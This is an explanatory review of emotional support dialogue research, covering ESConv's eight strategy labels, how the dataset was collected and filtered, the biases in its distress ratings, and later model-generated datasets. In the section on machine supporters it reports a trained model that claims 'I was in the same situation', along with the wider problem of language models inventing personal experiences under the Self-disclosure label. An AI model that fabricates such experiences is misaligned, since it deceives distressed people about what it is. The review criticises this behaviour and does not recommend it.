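# Strategy labels in emotional support dialogue, and choosing a strategy for the individual user

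## What is emotional support conversation, and what are its eight strategies?

An emotional support conversation is a dialogue in which a supporter, either a person or a computer model, tries to reduce the distress of another person, the seeker, and help them cope with its cause. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defined this as a task for dialogue systems and introduced ESConv, a dataset of text conversations between crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online. Before typing a message, each supporter chose from a list the kind of help they meant to give, such as asking a question or making a suggestion. These kinds of help are called support strategies, and choosing one for the next message is called strategy selection. Much of the later research tries to teach models to make that choice, and some of it tries to fit the choice to the individual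 seeker.

Research on AI dialogue systems for mental health has grown quickly. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies, including 9 from 2020 and 62 from 2023. One of its two samples of research from before large language models consisted of papers based on ESConv. Researchers still use the strategy labels with these models. For example, the prompts in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) list all eight, with definitions close to those of 2021.

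### The task

Liu and colleagues describe the seeker's state by a negative emotion such as anxiety, its intensity from 1 to 5, and the underlying problem. The supporter knows none of this when the conversation starts. They have to find out what the problem is, comfort the seeker, and then offer suggestions or information that help the seeker act on the problem. The conversation is effective if the emotion is less intense at the end than at the beginning.

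The same passage of the paper also gives a second criterion, that the supporter identifies the problem, comforts the seeker and provides solutions or suggestions. It presents this as a more concrete version of the first, but a conversation can meet one criterion without the other because the first concerns the seeker's state and the second the supporter's conduct. A seeker may feel better after venting to someone who never understood the problem, and a supporter may do everything properly without changing the seeker's rating. Neither criterion covers what happens after the chat ends.

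Liu and colleagues model emotional support conversation on support among peers, friends or family, not on professional counselling. They split a dialogue system's task into sub-problems: selecting a strategy and writing a reply that fits it, tracking the seeker's emotion as it changes, and measuring whether the support worked.

Two older tasks, emotional chatting and empathetic responding, sound similar to emotional support conversation. Emotional chatting aims to produce replies that express an emotion. *Emotional Chatting Machine* (2017) introduced a model that takes an emotion category as input and replies in that tone. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes empathetic responding as recognizing the conversation partner's feelings and replying accordingly. It also introduced a dataset of 25,000 conversations about emotional situations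 for training and testing.

Suppose a student writes that her school has closed. An emotional chatting system set to "sad" could answer that this is terrible news. An empathetic system would recognize and acknowledge her anxiety. A supporter would also ask what the closure means for her and help her think about what to do next. Liu and colleagues therefore treat empathy as one component of support. They also warn against skipping the questions, because advice such as going for a walk may be offensive or even harmful when the supporter hasn't understood the person's situation.

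### From Hill's helping skills to ESConv

The strategies come from a textbook model for training helpers. Clara Hill, a counselling psychologist at the University of Maryland, divides helping into exploration, insight and action, and assigns skills to each. *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills* (Hill, Spangler and colleagues, 2014) describes the model. During exploration, the helper builds a relationship with the client and gets them to talk about their thoughts and feelings, using open questions, restatements, reflections of feelings and disclosures of the helper's own feelings. In the action stage, which focuses on change, the helper gives information and direct guidance, or discloses strategies that have worked for them. The two may also work on relaxation, a decision, or changing or rehearsing a behaviour.

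Insight comes between the two, and its skills are harder. A challenge addresses a discrepancy in what the client thinks or says, or encourages them to see things in a new way. An interpretation offers a new explanation of the client's behaviour or feelings. Immediacy means talking openly about the current relationship between helper and client.

Liu and colleagues replaced insight with a stage they called comforting, which they define as support through empathy and understanding. They reasoned that insight usually requires the supporter to re-interpret the seeker's behaviour and feelings, which is difficult and risky for someone without much experience. They also left out skills, such as challenging, that they judged unsuitable for a dialogue system without professional supervision. Seven strategies remained, and they added a category called Others for anything else.

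With the first change, the seeker loses help in understanding their own part in a problem. If someone's third relationship has ended in the same way as the first two, a supporter can acknowledge the hurt in the comforting stage and suggest calling a friend in the action stage, but neither stage is meant to help that person notice the pattern. Hill's model also already included comfort, since reflection of feelings is part of exploration and her courses teach empathy throughout. The new middle stage therefore overlaps a good deal with her exploration stage.

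Because the scheme drops challenging, it has no separate label for disagreement. A supporter can still correct a factual mistake under Information, or ask a pointed question. But if a seeker insists he doesn't care about his degree and also says he lies awake over his exams, a supporter who points out the contradiction would have to label the message Others, the same label as "you're welcome", so a model trained on the labels could not use them to tell the two apart. The definition of success also discourages challenging, because a useful challenge may well leave a seeker more uncomfortable at the end of a conversation than a kind word would.

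The closing paper in a series by Hill, Spangler and colleagues (2014) offers some evidence on whether the caution was reasonable. It compared three studies of undergraduates who learned the insight skills after half a semester of practice in exploration. After a textbook reading and four hours of intensive training, the students' confidence in using challenges rose from 5.50 to 7.24 on a scale from 0 to 9, in interpretation from 5.67 to 6.67, and in immediacy from 4.61 to 6.48. The challenges they wrote in reply to written client statements also improved, but larger gains in confidence did not reliably go with larger improvements in the challenges. The researchers do not claim that the students could use the skills as experts do. Beginners can therefore start to learn these skills, but with far more preparation than a crowdworker is likely to get, so leaving challenging out of a crowdsourced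 dataset looks defensible. However, that decision was made with inexperienced human supporters in mind, and it also limited every model that learned from their messages.

Liu and colleagues kept the order of stages loose, as Hill advises. Exploration usually comes first, but a supporter may return to it at any time. The sixth edition of Hill's textbook, *Helping Skills* by Hill, Chui and Gerstenblith (2025), has since replaced the stages with a more fluid set of goals, which are still exploration, insight and action. Dialogue research has kept the adapted version. *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, which describes a more recent support system, uses exploration, comfort and action and does not treat them as a fixed sequence.

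### The eight labels

The definitions below paraphrase the ones that Liu and colleagues gave. The examples are theirs too, one of them shortened and one reworded.

| Label | What the supporter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem so that the seeker can put it into words; open questions are best, closed ones serve for details | "Can you talk more about your feelings at that time?" |
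| Restatement or Paraphrasing | Repeats the seeker's statements in a shorter form, so that they see the situation more clearly | "It sounds that you feel like everyone is ignoring you. Is it correct?" |
| Reflection of Feelings | Names and describes what the seeker feels | "I understand how anxious you are." |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience, or an emotion the supporter has in common with the seeker, to express empathy | "I feel the same way! I also don't know what to say to strangers." |
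| Affirmation and Reassurance | Affirms the seeker's strengths, motivation or abilities, and encourages them | "You've done your best and I believe you will get it!" |
| Providing Suggestions | Proposes ways to change the situation without telling the seeker what to do | "Could you try to take a few deep breaths?" |
| Information | Gives facts, data, opinions or resources, or answers a question | Research has found that enough sleep before an exam helps students do better |
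| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or gives support of a kind that fits no other label | "I am glad to help you!" |

This list omits some of Hill's distinctions. She separates disclosure of feelings, of insights and of strategies, and puts each in a different stage. In ESConv, "I was nervous too", "I later realized that I was angry with my father" and "what helped me was a timetable" would all count as Self-disclosure, although they serve quite different purposes for the reader.

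### A conversation about a closed school

Liu and colleagues give one annotated conversation as an example. In the survey before the chat, the seeker gave academic pressure as the problem and anxiety as the emotion, with an intensity of 5. The cause was the closure of the seeker's school during the pandemic. The supporter could not see any of this.

The seeker begins by saying they feel frustrated. The supporter asks why, in a message labeled Question, and learns that the school closed without warning. In the next message, an Affirmation and Reassurance, the supporter calls the news upsetting and stressful and praises the seeker for dealing with it. A Self-disclosure follows: "I know I would have been really frustrated if that happened to me." The platform then asks the seeker whether the messages helped, as it does after every two supporter messages. The seeker agrees and raises a new worry,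 that nobody knows what will happen to the final exams.

The supporter replies that they can see how that would be frustrating, which is labeled Restatement or Paraphrasing. The supporter then asks whether the seeker has thought of talking to their parents or a close friend, which is labeled Providing Suggestions. The printed version omits the middle of the conversation. At the end, the seeker says they feel better and will take some action this week, and the supporter closes with a pleasantry labeled Others. In the survey afterwards, the seeker rated the intensity of their emotion at 2.

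The example shows that a label can fit its message loosely. "I can see how that would make you frustrated" is labelled Restatement, but it names a feeling, so Reflection of Feelings would fit at least as well. The suggestion is phrased as a question, and in the self-disclosure the supporter only guesses how they would have felt, without describing an experience. These mismatches are understandable because supporters chose each label before writing the message, so it records what they intended. A model trained on such data has to infer that intention from the text alone.

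The fall from 5 to 2 means the support was effective by Liu and colleagues' definition. But the rating doesn't show which message helped, or how much the seeker would have calmed down anyway after typing about the problem to a stranger for some minutes. The record also ends too soon to show whether the seeker did anything about the problem that week.

### When the supporter is a machine

Models now learn from messages that people wrote. For some labels, it hardly matters whether the supporter is a person or a model. A question works the same way whoever asks it, and a fact about sleep and exams is right or wrong whoever states it. The difference matters more for labels that involve the supporter's own mind. "I believe you will get it" reports a belief, and from an old friend it is also evidence, because the friend knows what the seeker has managed before. A model has no such history with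 the seeker, although a crowdworker who met the seeker ten minutes ago has little more.

In self-disclosure, the supporter describes similar experiences they have had or emotions they share with the seeker. A language model has never gone to school or been through a break-up, so it has to invent such experiences if it follows this definition literally.

The problem was already present in 2021, when Liu and colleagues tested a small dialogue model trained on ESConv. In one chat they print, a seeker worries about a friend who drinks all day, and the trained model answers, under the label Self-disclosure, "I was in the same situation." They present this chat as an example of how training made the model more supportive. They criticize the untrained model, which goes on about its own life in the city, for talking about itself instead of attending to the seeker, but they don't mention that the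 trained model's claim is false.

How false a language model's self-disclosure is depends on its form. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025), a paper on testing the social abilities of language models, divides self-disclosure into two types. In the echo type, the supporter says what they would think or do in the seeker's place, as in "If it were me, I would probably explode on the spot!" In the story type, the supporter brings up a similar experience, such as crying under the quilt in the last year of high school. A model using the echo type offers a strained hypothetical, and one that claims such an experience as its own is making it up. But the story type also includes experiences that the supporter merely knows of, so a model can truthfully say that many students have described the same fear. That may not comfort anyone as much as "me too", since part of the value of a disclosure is presumably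 that one person has trusted another with something.

Wan, Labeau and Clavel (2024) raise the issue of AI self-disclosure in the ethics statement of *EmoDynamiX*, a paper about predicting the next strategy. In their example, a system expresses loneliness, which it could learn from training data written by people. They want a clear line between AI and humans, and they advise developers to use strategies like Self-disclosure cautiously and perhaps restrict them in real use. Developers could restrict them in *EmoDynamiX* because a separate component picks the strategy before a language model writes the reply, so a label can be ruled out at that step. However, the usual scoring penalises this restriction, because a model that never uses Self-disclosure is marked wrong on every turn where the human supporter chose it.

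### The measures in brief

Research on these systems relies on a small set of measures and testing methods.

- Strategy accuracy is the share of turns on which a model picks the label that the human supporter used. Wan and colleagues prefer F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each label, because a model can reach a flattering accuracy by mostly guessing the common labels.
- Perplexity shows how much probability a model gives to the human supporter's actual reply. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), and lower is better.
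- Word-overlap scores count the words or word sequences that a model's reply shares with the human one. BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L the longest run of words that both replies contain in the same order, gaps allowed.
- Pairwise human preference is the share of comparisons in which people choose one model over another. Liu and colleagues had each participant chat with two models in random order and then say which one comforted them better, which gave more helpful suggestions and which they preferred overall.
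- A simulated seeker is a language model that plays the person in distress, usually from a written description of a character and a problem.
- A model judge is a language model that scores the supporter's replies in place of a human rater.

A study can combine the last two, so that no person in distress takes part in the test conversations. In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025) tested supporter models on 120 invented seekers. GPT-4o-mini both played the seekers and rated the supporters' skills on a five-point scale.

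## How was ESConv collected, and what do its distress ratings show?

Much of the research on support strategies uses ESConv to train and test models. Lee and colleagues counted 330 citations of the dataset on Google Scholar by June 2025. It includes strategy labels and the seekers' own ratings of their negative emotion before and after the chat. On average, those ratings fell by almost two points on a five-point scale. How much that fall means depends on who took part, which conversations the researchers kept and which ratings they changed.

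### Recruiting the supporters

Liu and colleagues gave the 5,449 applicants for the supporter role a tutorial of eleven short units, one for each of the three stages and eight strategies. Each unit had an excerpt from an example conversation and a quiz question. Of the applicants, 425 (7.8%) passed.

With a pass rate that low, the tutorial must have selected people as well as taught them. Those who passed may already have been good at supporting others, or more patient with quizzes. Liu and colleagues did not test participants' skill before and after the tutorial, so it is unknown how much they learned from it.

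The first version of the dataset involved 854 workers, of whom 425 acted as supporters and 532 as seekers. Those two figures add up to 957, so 103 workers must have served in both roles. When they acted as seekers, they had already learned what a good supporter was meant to do, and this may have influenced their ratings.

Supporters chose one strategy per message, and the researchers encouraged anyone who wanted to use two to send two messages. Newly qualified supporters later reviewed 2,545 of the messages, 17.1% of the total. The researchers checked any label that more than 75% of its reviewers disagreed with, and changed 139 labels in all. More than 99% of the labels are therefore still the original supporter's choice, but some of these may not fit their messages well, because a label that two-thirds of its reviewers rejected would have stayed.

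### What the seekers reported

Before the chat, seekers chose one of five problems and one of seven emotions from menus that the researchers had drawn up after a pilot. They also rated the emotion's intensity, described the situation, and said whether the experience was current or from earlier in their lives. Ongoing depression was the most common problem (29.1%), followed by a job crisis (22.1%), a breakup (20.5%), problems with friends (15.1%) and academic pressure (13.2%). "Ongoing depression" is a menu choice, not a diagnosis. Anxiety, depression and sadness made up about 77% of the emotions chosen.

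During the chat, the seeker gave every pair of supporter messages one to five stars for helpfulness. Afterward, the seeker rated the intensity of the emotion again, along with the supporter's empathy and the relevance of their messages. The supporter rated how much detail the seeker had given.

### From 2,472 conversations to 1,053

Liu and colleagues collected 2,472 conversations. They removed those the seeker had not finished and those with fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. This step probably favoured chats that were going well, since a seeker who finds the supporter unhelpful has little reason to stay.

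An automatic rule then checked the remaining conversations against five thresholds:

- the seeker's emotion intensity fell by at least one point;
- the seeker rated the supporter's empathy at 3 or more;
- the seeker rated the relevance of the supporter's messages at 4 or more;
- the supporter's messages averaged at least 8 words;
- the seeker's messages averaged at least 6 words.

A conversation did not have to meet all five criteria. In the main text, the fall in intensity and the length of the seeker's messages are both required on the seeker's side, and the supporter has to meet two of the other three criteria. In the appendix, the fall in intensity counts as a fourth supporter criterion, and meeting three of the four is enough. The two rules differ only when the intensity did not fall by a point but empathy, relevance and message length were all good enough. Only the appendix's rule accepts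 such conversations. Liu and colleagues discuss 130 of them, so the appendix probably describes what they did.

To choose the thresholds, they asked three people with the supporters' training to judge whether each of 100 randomly chosen conversations gave effective support. They then compared these judgements with the results of different candidate rules, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The rule they adopted scored 0.576 on average. A stricter one, which required a relevance rating of 5, scored 0.590 but would have excluded more conversations. All the candidates they list require a fall in intensity of one or two points, so the comparison can't show whether removing that criterion would have lowered agreement with the judges.

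If a seeker didn't fill in the final survey, the conversation could still qualify if its last two helpfulness ratings were both five stars out of five. 1,053 conversations passed, which is 78.5% of the 1,342 and 43% of all those collected. They averaged about 30 messages and 22.6 minutes.

### How often supporters used each strategy

Most researchers now download a larger version of ESConv. A second round of collection brought the total to 1,300 conversations, according to CoAI Group's *Emotional-Support-Conversation* (2021), the page that accompanies the data. The shares of the eight strategy labels hardly changed.

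| Label | First version (1,053 conversations) | Later release (1,300 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 3,109 (20.9%) | 3,801 (20.7%) |
| Others | 2,696 (18.1%) | 3,341 (18.2%) |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | 2,388 (16.1%) | 2,827 (15.4%) |
| Providing Suggestions | 2,323 (15.6%) | 2,954 (16.1%) |
| Self-disclosure | 1,396 (9.4%) | 1,713 (9.3%) |
| Reflection of Feelings | 1,156 (7.8%) | 1,436 (7.8%) |
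| Information | 904 (6.1%) | 1,215 (6.6%) |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | 883 (5.9%) | 1,089 (5.9%) |
| All supporter messages | 14,855 | 18,376 |

The CoAI page gives two counts for Others, 3,661 and 3,341. In *Beyond Feeling Better*, Wang, Young and colleagues (2026) report a total of 18,376 for the release, which fits only the lower count. They also recoded a sample of the release by function.

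Reflection of Feelings and Restatement, the two skills Hill's helpers use to show that they have listened, together make up less than 14% of the messages. The mixed category "Others" accounts for 18%, so a model trained on ESConv learns from far more examples of it than of Reflection of Feelings.

Supporters mostly asked questions early in the conversation and made suggestions later, while affirmation stayed fairly constant throughout. The order of strategies varied widely, and the most common run of three (a question, an affirmation and another question) made up only about 2% of such runs.

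Of the 247 added conversations, 95 are about seven new problems, including sleep problems (28 conversations), issues with a parent (18) and school bullying (2). CoAI Group hoped the additions would help researchers study whether a model can apply what it has learned to new topics, but two conversations are too few to test this for bullying.

For research on individual seekers, it also matters whether one can recognise the same person in two conversations. Alubeto, in *[Dataset] Emotional Support Conversation Dataset*, describes a reformatted copy of the release that has 2,600 speakers for 1,300 conversations, which means two new speakers for each conversation. But the first version of the dataset alone had fewer workers than conversations, so some people must have taken part more than once. Because the copy counts them as new speakers each time, no one can use it to check whether a seeker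 who liked suggestions the first time liked them again.

### The helpfulness ratings

Seekers gave 6,213 star ratings in the first version. Half were five stars, 30% were four, and only 4% were one or two. Liu and colleagues divided each conversation into three phases and found that the average rating rose from 4.03 in the first to 4.30 in the second and 4.44 in the third. They take this as a sign that the supporters had enough training to make seekers feel better.

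The rise fits that reading, but it would also appear if the supporters had been ordinary. Early messages are often questions, which seldom make anyone feel better by themselves, even when they are necessary. Advice and encouragement are more likely to earn five stars, and advice is more common later in the conversation. Seekers may also rate more generously as they get to know the supporter, whom they are in effect rating. For the few conversations without a final survey, the filter required five stars at the end, which directly raises the last average.

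A single rating covers two messages, which often carry different labels. In the closed-school conversation, for example, one rating covers both an affirmation and a self-disclosure. If the seeker gives four stars, we can't tell which of the two messages the rating reflects.

### Selection on the outcome

The average emotion intensity fell from 4.04 before the conversations to 2.14 after them. Liu and colleagues say this shows that the support was effective, but one of their criteria for keeping a conversation was that the intensity had fallen by at least one point. Averaging results from cases chosen for those results is called selection on the outcome, and it can produce an apparent improvement where there was none.

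In an invented example, ten seekers all start at an intensity of 4 and talk to a supporter who has no effect. Their moods still change a little in twenty minutes, and afterwards they honestly report 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5, which still averages 4. If only those whose rating fell by at least one point are kept, three seekers remain, with ratings of 2, 3 and 3. This selection alone makes the average intensity appear to fall from 4 to 2.67.

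ESConv's filter was much less severe than this, but it could still have distorted the result. For a rough estimate, suppose the two averages describe the 1,053 conversations that passed, which Liu and colleagues don't state outright. If the 289 conversations rejected by the automatic rule had shown no change, the average fall across all 1,342 would be about 1.5 points instead of 1.9. If the 1,130 unfinished or too-short conversations had shown no change either, the fall would be about 0.8. Seekers in the rejected conversations may have felt worse afterwards, which would lower these figures further. Still, selection probably exaggerates the fall without accounting for all of it.

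The filter makes sense for building training data, because a model that imitates supporters should learn from conversations that seem to have gone well. It becomes a problem only when someone quotes the filtered set's averages as evidence that the support worked.

### The ratings that the researchers revised

Some of the ratings used in the arithmetic above are not the seekers' own. In 130 conversations, the intensity had not fallen by at least one point, although the other three criteria were met. Liu and colleagues reviewed these conversations and concluded that most of the seekers had misread the scale and rated how positive they felt, so that a 5 meant "very well". They checked each case against the seeker's answer to an open survey question and the star ratings from the chat, then revised the intensity. They kept 92% of the 130, or about 120 conversations, in the dataset with revised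 ratings. These make up 11% of the first version.

Their explanation is plausible. Someone who gives five stars throughout, writes that they feel much better and then marks the strongest possible negative emotion has most likely read the scale backwards. The evidence is weaker in other cases. A man whose mother is seriously ill may give five stars because he is grateful to a stranger for listening, and still be as sad as he was before. His star ratings would look the same as those of a seeker who had misread the scale. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the 130 were clear cases, or whether two people revising the same conversation would have chosen the same number.

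The check also worked in only one direction. A seeker who read the scale backwards both times and felt worse after the chat might mark 2 before it, meaning a low mood, and 1 after it, meaning a lower one. This would be recorded as a one-point drop in negative emotion, so her conversation would pass the filter without further review. Correcting misreadings that hide an improvement but not those that hide a decline biases the average towards improvement, even if every correction is right.

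The revision also means that the star ratings and final intensity ratings are no longer independent. The star ratings helped determine the final intensity in these 120 or so conversations, so any correlation between high star ratings and a large fall in intensity is partly a result of the revision.

### No comparison group

Even a complete set of uncorrected ratings would not show what caused the fall in distress, because every seeker talked to a supporter and no comparison group spent the same time doing something else. People tend to seek help when they feel particularly bad, and such moments usually ease somewhat without help, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Putting a problem into words may also bring relief, regardless of who reads it.

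The setting also encouraged favourable answers. Liu and colleagues told the workers the purpose of the study, as research ethics requires, and the platform repeatedly prompted them to say whether the messages had made them feel better. A paid worker who has repeatedly said yes is unlikely to report no change at the end.

A fairer test would randomly assign seekers to spend the same 22 minutes with a trained supporter, an untrained stranger, or an empty text box. Differences between the groups' final ratings would then show what the supporter added. Without such a comparison, the ratings show that most of these seekers reported feeling better, but not how much of the improvement was due to the supporter.

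### Real problems or imagined ones?

It is also unclear whether the ratings describe the seeker's past or present feelings. Liu and colleagues report that 75.2% of the conversations came from the seeker's current experience, which leaves about a quarter based on the past. Before the chat, someone discussing last year's breakup might rate how much it hurt at the time. If she then rates how much it hurts now, the intensity could fall even if the supporter didn't help.

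*PAL* (Cheng, Sabour and colleagues, 2022), which presents a model that uses the seeker's persona, describes the same data collection differently. According to its ethics statement, participants had to create "imaginary situations" and play a support seeker in them, without giving personal information. This account is hard to dismiss as an outsider's mistake, because Sahand Sabour and Minlie Huang co-wrote both *PAL* and the ESConv paper.

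Both accounts may be partly true. In their survey, Liu and colleagues asked only whether a situation was current or past, so a worker who had made one up could not say so. Workers may also have started from their own lives and changed the details for privacy. But the ratings mean very different things under the two accounts. If a worker really was anxious about losing her job and her rating fell from 4 to 2, she was reporting a change in her own anxiety. If she was acting, she was guessing how such a person would respond to a kind stranger, and her guess would tend to follow the usual script in which the stranger helps. Cheng and colleagues themselves use the fall in intensity to measure how well the support worked.

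### What the seekers wrote

The seekers' messages provide a partial check on the surveys. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used all 1,300 conversations as a human benchmark for AI-written counselling dialogues. The study used a language model to label the emotion in each message, then converted the labels into distress scores. By this measure, 95.2% of the conversations began negative and 67.3% ended positive. On average, the first clearly positive message came a little past the halfway point.

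The improvement therefore shows in the seekers' words as well as in their survey answers. But these are the filtered conversations, and some of the apparent improvement may be politeness. Gratitude, which counts as positive, was the second most common emotion label for seekers, after neutral. Almost anyone would thank a helpful stranger after a twenty-minute conversation, whether or not they felt better.

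Gong and colleagues also found that the seeker's next message showed less distress after 48% of suggestions and 45% of affirmations, but after only 30% of questions. Suggestions come late, when distress is already falling, and questions invite the seeker to describe what is wrong, so these figures don't mean that supporters should ask less and advise more. The choice of strategy explained only 1.9% of the change in distress from one seeker message to the next.

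That figure may understate how much the choice matters. Supporters picked strategies to suit the moment. If they usually picked well, every strategy would be followed by about the same relief, just as two medicines look equally good when doctors give each one to the patients it suits. A question that uncovers the real problem may also bring relief ten messages later, which a comparison of neighbouring messages would miss. The figure also depends on how the turns were labelled. Gong and colleagues relabelled the strategies, and only 3.4% of supporter turns in their analysis count as Reflection of Feelings, against 7.8% by the supporters' own labels.

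The seeker's final rating is also only loosely related to the text. Kim and colleagues built a model from ESConv's ratings to predict the intensity of distress after a conversation. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.345 with the actual ratings, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation. The model may have been weak. The filter also makes prediction harder, because it removed many of the seekers who still felt bad at the end, which narrowed the range of ratings. Or the ratings may depend on things that aren't in the text, such as how a seeker interpreted the scale or whether the problem was real.

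## How do later datasets differ from ESConv?

Later datasets are mostly larger than ESConv, because language models wrote most or all of their conversations. This saves the cost of recruiting and training hundreds of supporters, but a simulated seeker has no distress to rate before and after the chat. Other researchers re-examined ESConv and questioned its basic unit, a single message with a single label.

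### Several strategies in one turn

ESConv's supporters could combine strategies by sending several messages in a row. In *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated everything a supporter sent before the seeker replied as one turn. Of 13,767 turns, 2,525 (18%) contained more than one strategy, and the longest contained seven.

Researchers had usually split ESConv into one example per supporter message, with the model given the conversation so far and predicting the next supporter message and its label. Suppose a seeker writes that her manager shouted at her in front of the team. The supporter answers "That must have been humiliating" (Reflection of Feelings) and then "Has he done this before?" (Question). This method makes two test items from the exchange. In the first, the model has to answer the seeker, and in the second,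 it has to continue a reply that somebody else began. A system in real use faces the second task only if it has already decided to send another message. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of ESConv's 18,376 supporter messages are continuations, depending on how one treats greetings.

Strategy accuracy therefore mixes two skills. The method also penalises a general language model for writing the reflection and the question together, as the human supporter in effect did, because each test item has only one of them as its correct answer.

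Bai and colleagues redefined the task so that the conversation always ends with the seeker's message and the model must produce the supporter's whole turn, as an ordered sequence of strategies with the text for each. The data contain 258 distinct strategy sequences, or 193 if neighbouring messages with the same label count as one, compared with eight possible answers before.

Their best model on this measure, which plans a strategy for each message before writing it, reproduced the human sequence on 19% of test turns. Six raters with a background in psychology scored replies to 25 conversation histories on a seven-point scale. For comforting, they gave this model 3.72 and gave 4.66 to a model that matched only 2% of the human sequences. The sample is small, and the raters said they favoured long, comprehensive replies, but the result suggests that a seeker's message often has several good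 answers and that the label records only one of them. Longer sequences add to the problem because they give a model more ways to differ from the human supporter without being wrong.

### Letting a model finish the conversation

In *AugESC*, Zheng, Sabour and colleagues (2022) treated data collection as text completion. They trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on 100 ESConv conversations. They gave it 8,950 opening messages about negative experiences from Rashkin and colleagues' dataset of empathetic conversations. The model completed each conversation ten times, writing both speakers' turns. Automatic filters removed conversations that were unfinished, lopsided, or too different in length from ESConv's, leaving about 65,000 of the 89,500.

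AugESC's main gain over ESConv was in topics. Words that distinguish ESConv from AugESC include "pandemic", "unemployment", "zoom", "survey" and "mturk" (Amazon's crowdwork platform). The last two suggest that some workers evidently talked about the job they were doing. AugESC has more about cars, dogs, neighbours and the police.

AugESC has no explicit strategy labels, as A, Sahu and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*. Researchers can use it to teach a model how supportive conversations usually go, but to train strategy selection, they have to add the labels themselves.

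*Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs* (2023) introduced *ExTES*, a dataset that people and a large language model built together by repeatedly extending a collection of conversations. It has 16 strategy categories, twice as many as ESConv. In *SweetieChat*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2024) compared the vocabulary of conversations within each dataset and found very little variety in ExTES. They blame direct prompting, since a model given similar instructions each time tends to write similar conversations.

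### ServeForEmo: a separate model picks the strategy

Ye and colleagues had a second complaint about language models, which is that they hurry to reassure and advise before they have understood the problem. For their own dataset, ServeForEmo, they therefore took the choice of strategy away from the model that writes the replies. Three models take part in each conversation:

- The seeker, played by GPT-4o, has a problem, a specific scenario and a profile with details such as name, gender, occupation, personality traits and hobbies.
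- The strategy counsellor, a LLaMA model trained on ESConv's labels, reads the conversation so far and picks the most probable of the eight strategies.
- The supporter, also GPT-4o, writes a reply that follows this strategy.

To vary the seekers, Ye and colleagues expanded ESConv's 13 problem types to 45. They started with 1,000 example conversations and 100 handwritten profiles, and had GPT-4o invent new scenarios and profiles from them. They then added the new conversations and profiles to the pool of examples for later ones. After filtering and human review, the dataset had 3,757 conversations and 62,863 messages. These conversations vary more than ESConv's on the vocabulary measure they used.

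ServeForEmo's labels look the same as ESConv's, but an ESConv label records what a person intended to do before writing, whereas a ServeForEmo label is an instruction from one model, the counsellor, to another. The counsellor chooses the label by guessing what an ESConv supporter would have done. If it guesses badly, any model trained on the data learns to treat the mistake as correct.

Ye and colleagues take the strong similarity between the two datasets' strategy shares as evidence that the counsellor works well, but training it on ESConv would produce some similarity in any case. Affirmations and suggestions, which language models supposedly overuse, make up 45% of ServeForEmo's labels and 31% of ESConv's. Part of this gap comes from the removal of greetings, which are labelled Others, but the shares are still 48% and 38% when Others is left out of both datasets. The separate counsellor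 may well have reduced the bias compared with GPT-4o on its own, but the conversations still contain more reassurance and advice than the human ones.

The counsellor in ServeForEmo never sees the seeker's profile and picks a strategy from the conversation alone. If the profile describes a seeker as reserved, this can affect the strategy only through what she writes. The dataset therefore has varied seekers, but it doesn't directly pair a kind of person with the support that suits them.

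### SocialSim: personas and reasoning

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) built the personas in *SocialSim* from real posts in PsyQA, a Chinese psychological question-and-answer dataset. They removed posts on sensitive topics such as suicide and posts with very short descriptions. GPT-4 translated the remaining 3,229 posts into English and turned each into a persona with fields for age, gender, occupation, personality, emotions, past attempts to solve the problem and current goals. Where a post lacked a detail, GPT-4 could infer a plausible one, and people then checked the results.

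Real conversations leave many of these fields empty. *From Personas to Talks* (2025) extracted 1,155 personas from ESConv and obtained an age for 901 of them, but a gender for only 417. Complete personas make it easier to study individual seekers, but some of the details are guesses. If GPT-4 infers that a worried parent is a woman, or that a shy student is introverted, anyone who later looks for a link between traits and problems will find the stereotype in the data.

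GPT-4 then wrote each whole conversation, using one of 50 ESConv conversations as an example. Before every supporter message, it had to work through four steps: the seeker's situation, what the seeker is thinking, what the seeker is likely to do, and which strategy fits. In one of the generated conversations, a 32-year-old software developer says that she is overwhelmed by the tension between her children. GPT-4 reasons that she doesn't know how to improve their relationship and is asking for advice, so the supporter should ask a question to learn more. After she explains that the younger child breaks the older one's toys, GPT-4 chooses a restatement.

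This gives a model more to learn from than a bare label, since it connects the choice to a reason. But the same GPT-4 call wrote the seeker's lines, the supporter's reasoning and the supporter's lines, all with access to the persona, so the reasoning can draw on facts that the seeker has not mentioned yet. A model trained on such examples may learn to guess confidently what people think, without having the persona that made the guesses in the examples correct.

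The finished dataset, SSConv, has 3,229 conversations averaging 24 messages each. To test whether the conversations reflect the personas, Chen and colleagues compared how many words each message shares with the seeker's own persona and with a random other persona. Supporters' messages overlapped more with the seeker's own. This shows that the messages are on topic, but the persona includes a description of the problem, so a supporter who gave the same advice to everyone with that problem would also pass the test.

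Chen and colleagues also had 30 trained workers rate 30 conversations from each of several datasets on a scale from 0 to 3, with three workers per conversation.

| Dataset | Understanding | Helpfulness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSConv | 2.86 | 2.79 | 2.57 |
| SSConv, strategy step only | 2.51 | 2.60 | 2.47 |
| ExTES | 2.68 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| ESConv | 2.49 | 2.16 | 2.25 |
| AugESC | 1.58 | 1.46 | 1.82 |

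The full reasoning improved the ratings, which supports its use. The last column is harder to interpret, because GPT-4's conversations were rated more human-like than conversations between humans. Real chats contain digressions and remarks about the crowdwork platform, so the raters may have given tidier conversations higher scores. They also rated how well the supporter relieved the seeker's distress, but in three of these four datasets the seeker and the distress were fictional.

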